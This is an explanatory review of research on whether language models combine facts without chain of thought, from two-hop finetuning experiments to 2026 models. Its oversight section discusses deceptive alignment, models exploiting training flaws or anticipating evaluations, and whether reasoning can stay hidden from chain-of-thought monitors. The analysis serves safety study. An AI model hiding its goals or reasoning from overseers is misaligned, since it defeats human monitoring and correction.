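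Balesni, Korbak and Evans adopted this mixed design for their revision. They built 17 datasets of around 20 invented facts each, linking fictional people to real things. One such fact is that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama 3 8B had already learned something about Scala, so after finetuning the researchers could ask who created Nadia's favourite language. The answer, Martin Odersky, never appeared in the finetuning data, and because Nadia is invented, no earlier training text could have linked her to him.

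Llama answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it could always combine two facts that it recalled separately, it would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly (0.99 × 0.65).

Some of the 20% may also be lucky guesses. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran a version of the same benchmark with 1,380 questions. Llama 3 8B answered 8% correctly before it had learned any of the invented facts, presumably because some of the answers are easy to guess. Ordinary finetuning raised this to 17%, so guessing could account for up to half of the correct answers. But the revision also compares the probability of each right answer with that of answers shuffled from other questions in the same test set. The right answers were clearly more probable, a difference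 that guessing common answers would not produce.

Shi also tried both bridge-entity penalties on this benchmark, and neither helped much, with scores between 16% and 22%. Accuracy rose to 49% with a method that trains the model to have the same internal state after a description of the bridge entity as after the entity's actual name. For comparison, the model reached at most 67% when the question named the entity itself. The method uses no two-hop examples, so Llama must already have been able to take the second step in many of the cases where it failed after ordinary finetuning.

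Balesni and his co-authors say they have no good explanation for why Llama can sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one but never two invented facts. In preliminary tests, they found that differences in learning rate, paraphrasing and the number of passes through the data were not responsible.

### Can overseers rely on written reasoning?

In the original paper, Balesni and colleagues drew a hopeful conclusion for AI safety. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, would have to plan in order to pursue a goal its developers did not want. If it cannot combine even two facts silently, it will have to write its plan in its chain of thought, where a person or another model can read it. They applied the same reasoning to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals by behaving as its developers wish. If deceptive alignment requires latent reasoning,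 severe limits on latent reasoning make it less of a threat.

The argument works only if the limit is general, and the mixed experiment showed that it is not. If models always had to write out the steps of a simple two-hop question, they would surely have to write out a complicated scheme too. The tests on real-world facts can't establish a general limit either. In 2024, the researchers cited nine leading models' failures on many types of real-world question as support for the curse. The revision extends these tests to 19 models but moves them to an appendix, because a model that answers correctly may have memorised the answer or seen the facts together.

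The researchers also came to doubt that trivia questions are a good proxy for the reasoning that raises safety concerns. A model trying to exploit a flaw in its training, or to work out how its developers will evaluate it, may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt. It may also represent them more prominently in its weights than an isolated fact about somebody's spouse. Models might therefore be able to reason about these things without writing out the steps, even if they fail on questions like the one about Russ and Hay. The researchers now recommend testing oversight directly, by having agents attempt realistic tasks while another model monitors their chain of thought for misbehaviour.

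One commenter on the forum thought the researchers had retreated too far. The commenter argued that basic findings about how models learn differently from people are valuable, and that the reversal curse had been more informative than a recent Google DeepMind paper that tested monitoring more directly. Failing to find a second such curse did not mean that no others existed. One of the researchers conceded that they might have overreacted to not finding something like the reversal curse when they had expected to. They were still reluctant to draw conclusions about agents from simple questions put to models that were not the most advanced, especially without an explanation for the results.

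Another commenter considered the work weak evidence that multi-step reasoning is a problem for models, and suggested that a model trained on only two facts about Hay may not have formed a concept of Hay. A third had worked on *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, which found that transformers seem to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions latently, but not when they use chain of thought. For this reason, the commenter would be surprised if models could flexibly combine many of the facts they know, particularly rare ones. A weaker form of the oversight argument might then hold, in which models still have to write out long chains of reasoning about obscure facts but can take some short steps silently. The researcher who replied agreed that latent two-hop reasoning is unreliable, and said they had not meant to imply that it "just works".

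## Why is combining facts hard, and how well do newer models do it?

Balesni and his co-authors could not explain why Llama never combined two invented facts, but they guessed that the network represents a name differently as an output than as an input. A model that learns that Russ's spouse is Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns what should follow "Hay" as an input. The result of the first step would then be in the wrong form for the second. Real names such as Scala appear in both roles throughout pretraining, which might be why models do better when the second fact is a real one.

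### Inside an eight-layer model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in detail in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 single facts linking 2,000 entities, all written in meaningless symbols. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop questions with direct answers, which used only 95% of the facts. The model saw the other 2,000 facts only on their own.

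The researchers then tested the model on new combinations. They also tested a looped version, explained below.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| used in two-hop training | used in two-hop training | 100% | 100% |
| learned alone | used in two-hop training | improves late in training | 97% |
| used in two-hop training | learned alone | near chance | 97% |
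| learned alone | learned alone | near chance | 84% |

For the standard model, everything depended on the second fact. If the model had only learned that fact alone, more training did not help.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues first identified which entity the internal state at each layer represented. By layer 5, the model had usually identified the bridge entity. They then tried patching, or copying part of the internal state from one run of the network into another. For example, if "Russ's spouse" and "Kim's neighbour" both refer to Hay, they would take the layer-5 state produced by one description and insert it into a two-hop question that used the other.

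Early in training, the model usually answered wrongly after the swap. Later it answered correctly, so it had come to represent an entity in the same way whichever fact led to it. For facts from the two-hop training questions, this change came just as the model began to answer new combinations of them. For facts learned alone, it came later, as the model began to use them correctly as the first step. The first step was therefore working, so the fault had to be in the second.

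When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues tested this by approximating the upper layers with a single matrix multiplication. The fit was almost perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. A fact the model has only seen alone is thus available in the lower layers, but by the time the model has identified the bridge entity, the computation has already passed those layers.

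If this account is right, teaching the missing facts to the upper layers should help. The researchers trained only those layers on the 2,000 facts, which they presented as internal states instead of symbols, and they included no two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had been failing.

A looped transformer solves the problem more neatly by running the same layers more than once. In Zhang's version, the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the bridge entity found in the first pass goes back through the layers that store the second fact. Sharing weights also pushes inputs and intermediate results into a common form. The researchers compared the bridge entity's representation at layer 5 with its representation as an ordinary input, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity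 was 0.81 in the looped model and almost exactly 0 in the standard one, which fits Balesni and colleagues' guess. On ordinary-language questions based on real-world data, looped models scored between 62% and 79% when the second fact had been learned alone.

The account fits most of the finetuning experiments. The questions about Russ and Hay combined two facts learned alone, the hardest case in the table. By contrast, Llama may well have used facts about Scala as a second step during pretraining. But Feng and colleagues had some success with an invented fact as the second step, which Zhang's standard model could never do. Ordinary finetuning of a large pretrained model seems to put at least some new facts where the later layers can use them.

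### The cost in storage and data

If an ordinary transformer can't return to its earlier layers, it needs a second copy of each fact in a later layer. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, looked for this duplication by measuring how much information a network stores. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer holds about two bits per weight. The researchers trained models with between 250,000 and 15 million weights on invented people with 17 kinds of relationship, and compared three ways a model might answer two-hop questions. Memorising every two-hop answer would take about 17 times as much space as storing each fact once, while storing each fact twice would take double the space.

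The two-copy scheme came closest to two bits per weight, except when the models wrote out the middle step. The researchers do not consider this conclusive, because they tried only a limited range of model and dataset sizes and were testing the two-bit figure and the two-copy scheme together. (On single facts, their models held only about 1.6 bits per weight.) They also failed to find the bridge entity in the models' internal states. But the models' mistakes on held-out questions also supported the two-copy scheme, since the models could use a fact in a given position only if they had practised it there. Zhang's model was more flexible about the first fact, though only after long training.

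Longer chains also need far more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, with 20 relations such as "instructor". After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, the model answered new ones almost perfectly. It needed 200,000 examples to get above 80% on three-hop questions, and two million to do the same on four-hop questions.

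Longer chains seem to need more data because there are more possible combinations of relations. Twenty relations make 400 two-step sequences, 8,000 three-step ones and 160,000 four-step ones. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. They describe the growth in required data as exponential, but three chain lengths are weak evidence for that, and on a smaller dataset the multiples were only five and 20. Training on easier questions first reduced the data needed, but longer chains still required more. They also give a theoretical argument that the number of layers has to grow with the number of hops.

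### Keeping shortcuts out of the test

Experiments on small models trained from scratch don't show how well commercial models combine the facts they already know. Testing that requires natural facts, which again let models use shortcuts. Suppose we ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer "the United States" without working out the year, because she is American and her name often appears near the country's. It might also guess the United States for any question about a host country.

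Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test of 7,232 questions to prevent this. They kept a question only if its first and last items never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. They also removed questions that a model could still answer with the person's name deleted, and responses in which the model wrote out the middle step. They then counted how often a model combined two facts it could recall separately.

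GPT-4o succeeded 7.6% of the time without chain of thought and 92.8% of the time with it. Across the models tested, scores were about three times higher on a similar set of questions without these precautions. An older test was also flawed, because the first and last items in 85% of its questions appeared together in a single public collection of training text.

GPT-4o succeeded 84.5% of the time when the bridge entity was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. The overall score mostly reflects the year questions, which made up more than nine in ten of the total, and the country score is based on fewer than 170 questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in the models' training text. That would fit the small-model experiments, in which practice at combining facts matters so much.

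### Models of 2026

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested newer models on chains of unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
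| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Opus and Gemini scores are for prompts with filler tokens, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model extra computation before it answers. Without the filler, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, while Opus scored 17% and 5%.

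Gemini's scores are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt discouraged it by giving the model 20 worked examples and supplying the start of its response, then marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. This set-up may have lowered the scores. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes used hidden reasoning, which would have raised them.

Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a set that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus scored 52% on two-hop questions, up from 31%, while Gemini scored 53%, down from 60%. These percentages therefore can't be compared directly with those of Yang and colleagues.

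OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can follow longer chains. In an informal test that month, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 24 newly written prompts, with 540 samples per model and no reasoning tokens reported. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. It could manage roughly four or five hops, even when some of the facts were fairly obscure, while Sol could manage two or three.

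In one question, the model is given Belgrade and has to recall which inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element whose atomic number equals that count. Harder versions describe the starting city instead of naming it.

| How the question gives the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
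| the same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These are among the most striking results of a small, unsystematic test, but the steady fall in Astra's scores suggests that it was working through the chain. A model that had memorised the answer to the last version should not score so much lower on it than on the first.

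A broader measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Think Fast*, a paper from earlier in 2026, measured this for answers without chain of thought and put GPT-5.5 at three minutes. Its median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. In a follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), the same team put Astra between eight minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes.

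That estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so there were too few hard tasks to show where it begins to fail. On the short-answer tasks alone, the standard calculation gave two and a half hours. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

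On a lookup task with chains of up to ten steps, accuracy rose from 63% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Astra. On a causal reasoning task, it rose from 44% to 100%. But Astra solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5, so the improvement varies across multi-step tasks.

### Did looping make the difference?

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026, *Fortune*) described reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited looping to keep the model's written reasoning legible. OpenAI attributes Astra's better performance without chain of thought to greater general intelligence, not to looping.

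Zhang's experiments give some reason to suspect looping. A second pass through the layers lets a model return to facts stored in its early layers, which a multi-hop question requires. The model also carries a full internal state into that pass, which can hold much more than the single token it passes on when it writes out a step. The person who ran the 24-prompt test leans towards this explanation, and objects that calling the model "more intelligent" doesn't explain how it retrieves so many facts in sequence.

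On the other hand, two-hop scores had already risen sixfold between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Astra also improved on tests that depend much less on chaining facts. Better training data and methods could account for much of this improvement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This limits how much looping there can be but doesn't rule it out as the cause, because Zhang's model ran its layers only twice. To settle the question, someone would have to train two large models on the same data, one looped and one not.

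### Seven sentences that defeat a smaller model

The results for Astra and Gemini seem at first to conflict with the later part of *Physics of Language Models*, in which models with up to 8 billion weights struggled with two hops even when the facts were in the prompt. Allen-Zhu gave each model three statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and three such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The best 8-billion-weight models scored about 50%, and all the smaller models scored within five percentage points of guessing. The same models answered almost perfectly when the prompt stated the person's year directly, so the difficulty came from the extra hop.

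The obvious difference is size, since Allen-Zhu's largest models are probably far smaller than Gemini 3 Pro or Astra. He accepts that larger models may well do better. His results also date from 2025 and concern base models rather than finished chatbots.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yao's much smaller GPT-2 answered two-hop questions almost perfectly after 20,000 examples. Allen-Zhu's models trained on a trillion tokens of high-quality web text, which may give models little practice at combining two facts in a single step. He recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining instead of saving them for later stages.

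The form of the test may matter too. Allen-Zhu's models were given a short instruction but no worked examples, and had to keep track of six random full names. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 an easier test, with tables in the prompt listing every possible answer to each step. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus made no mistakes on two or three hops and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. A model of that class can evidently combine facts given in the prompt, but no one has varied size, training data and task separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

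Allen-Zhu expects that a model large enough to learn two-hop reasoning from ordinary text would still fail at three hops. Gemini's scores fall similarly, from 60% on two hops to 34% on three and roughly chance on four.
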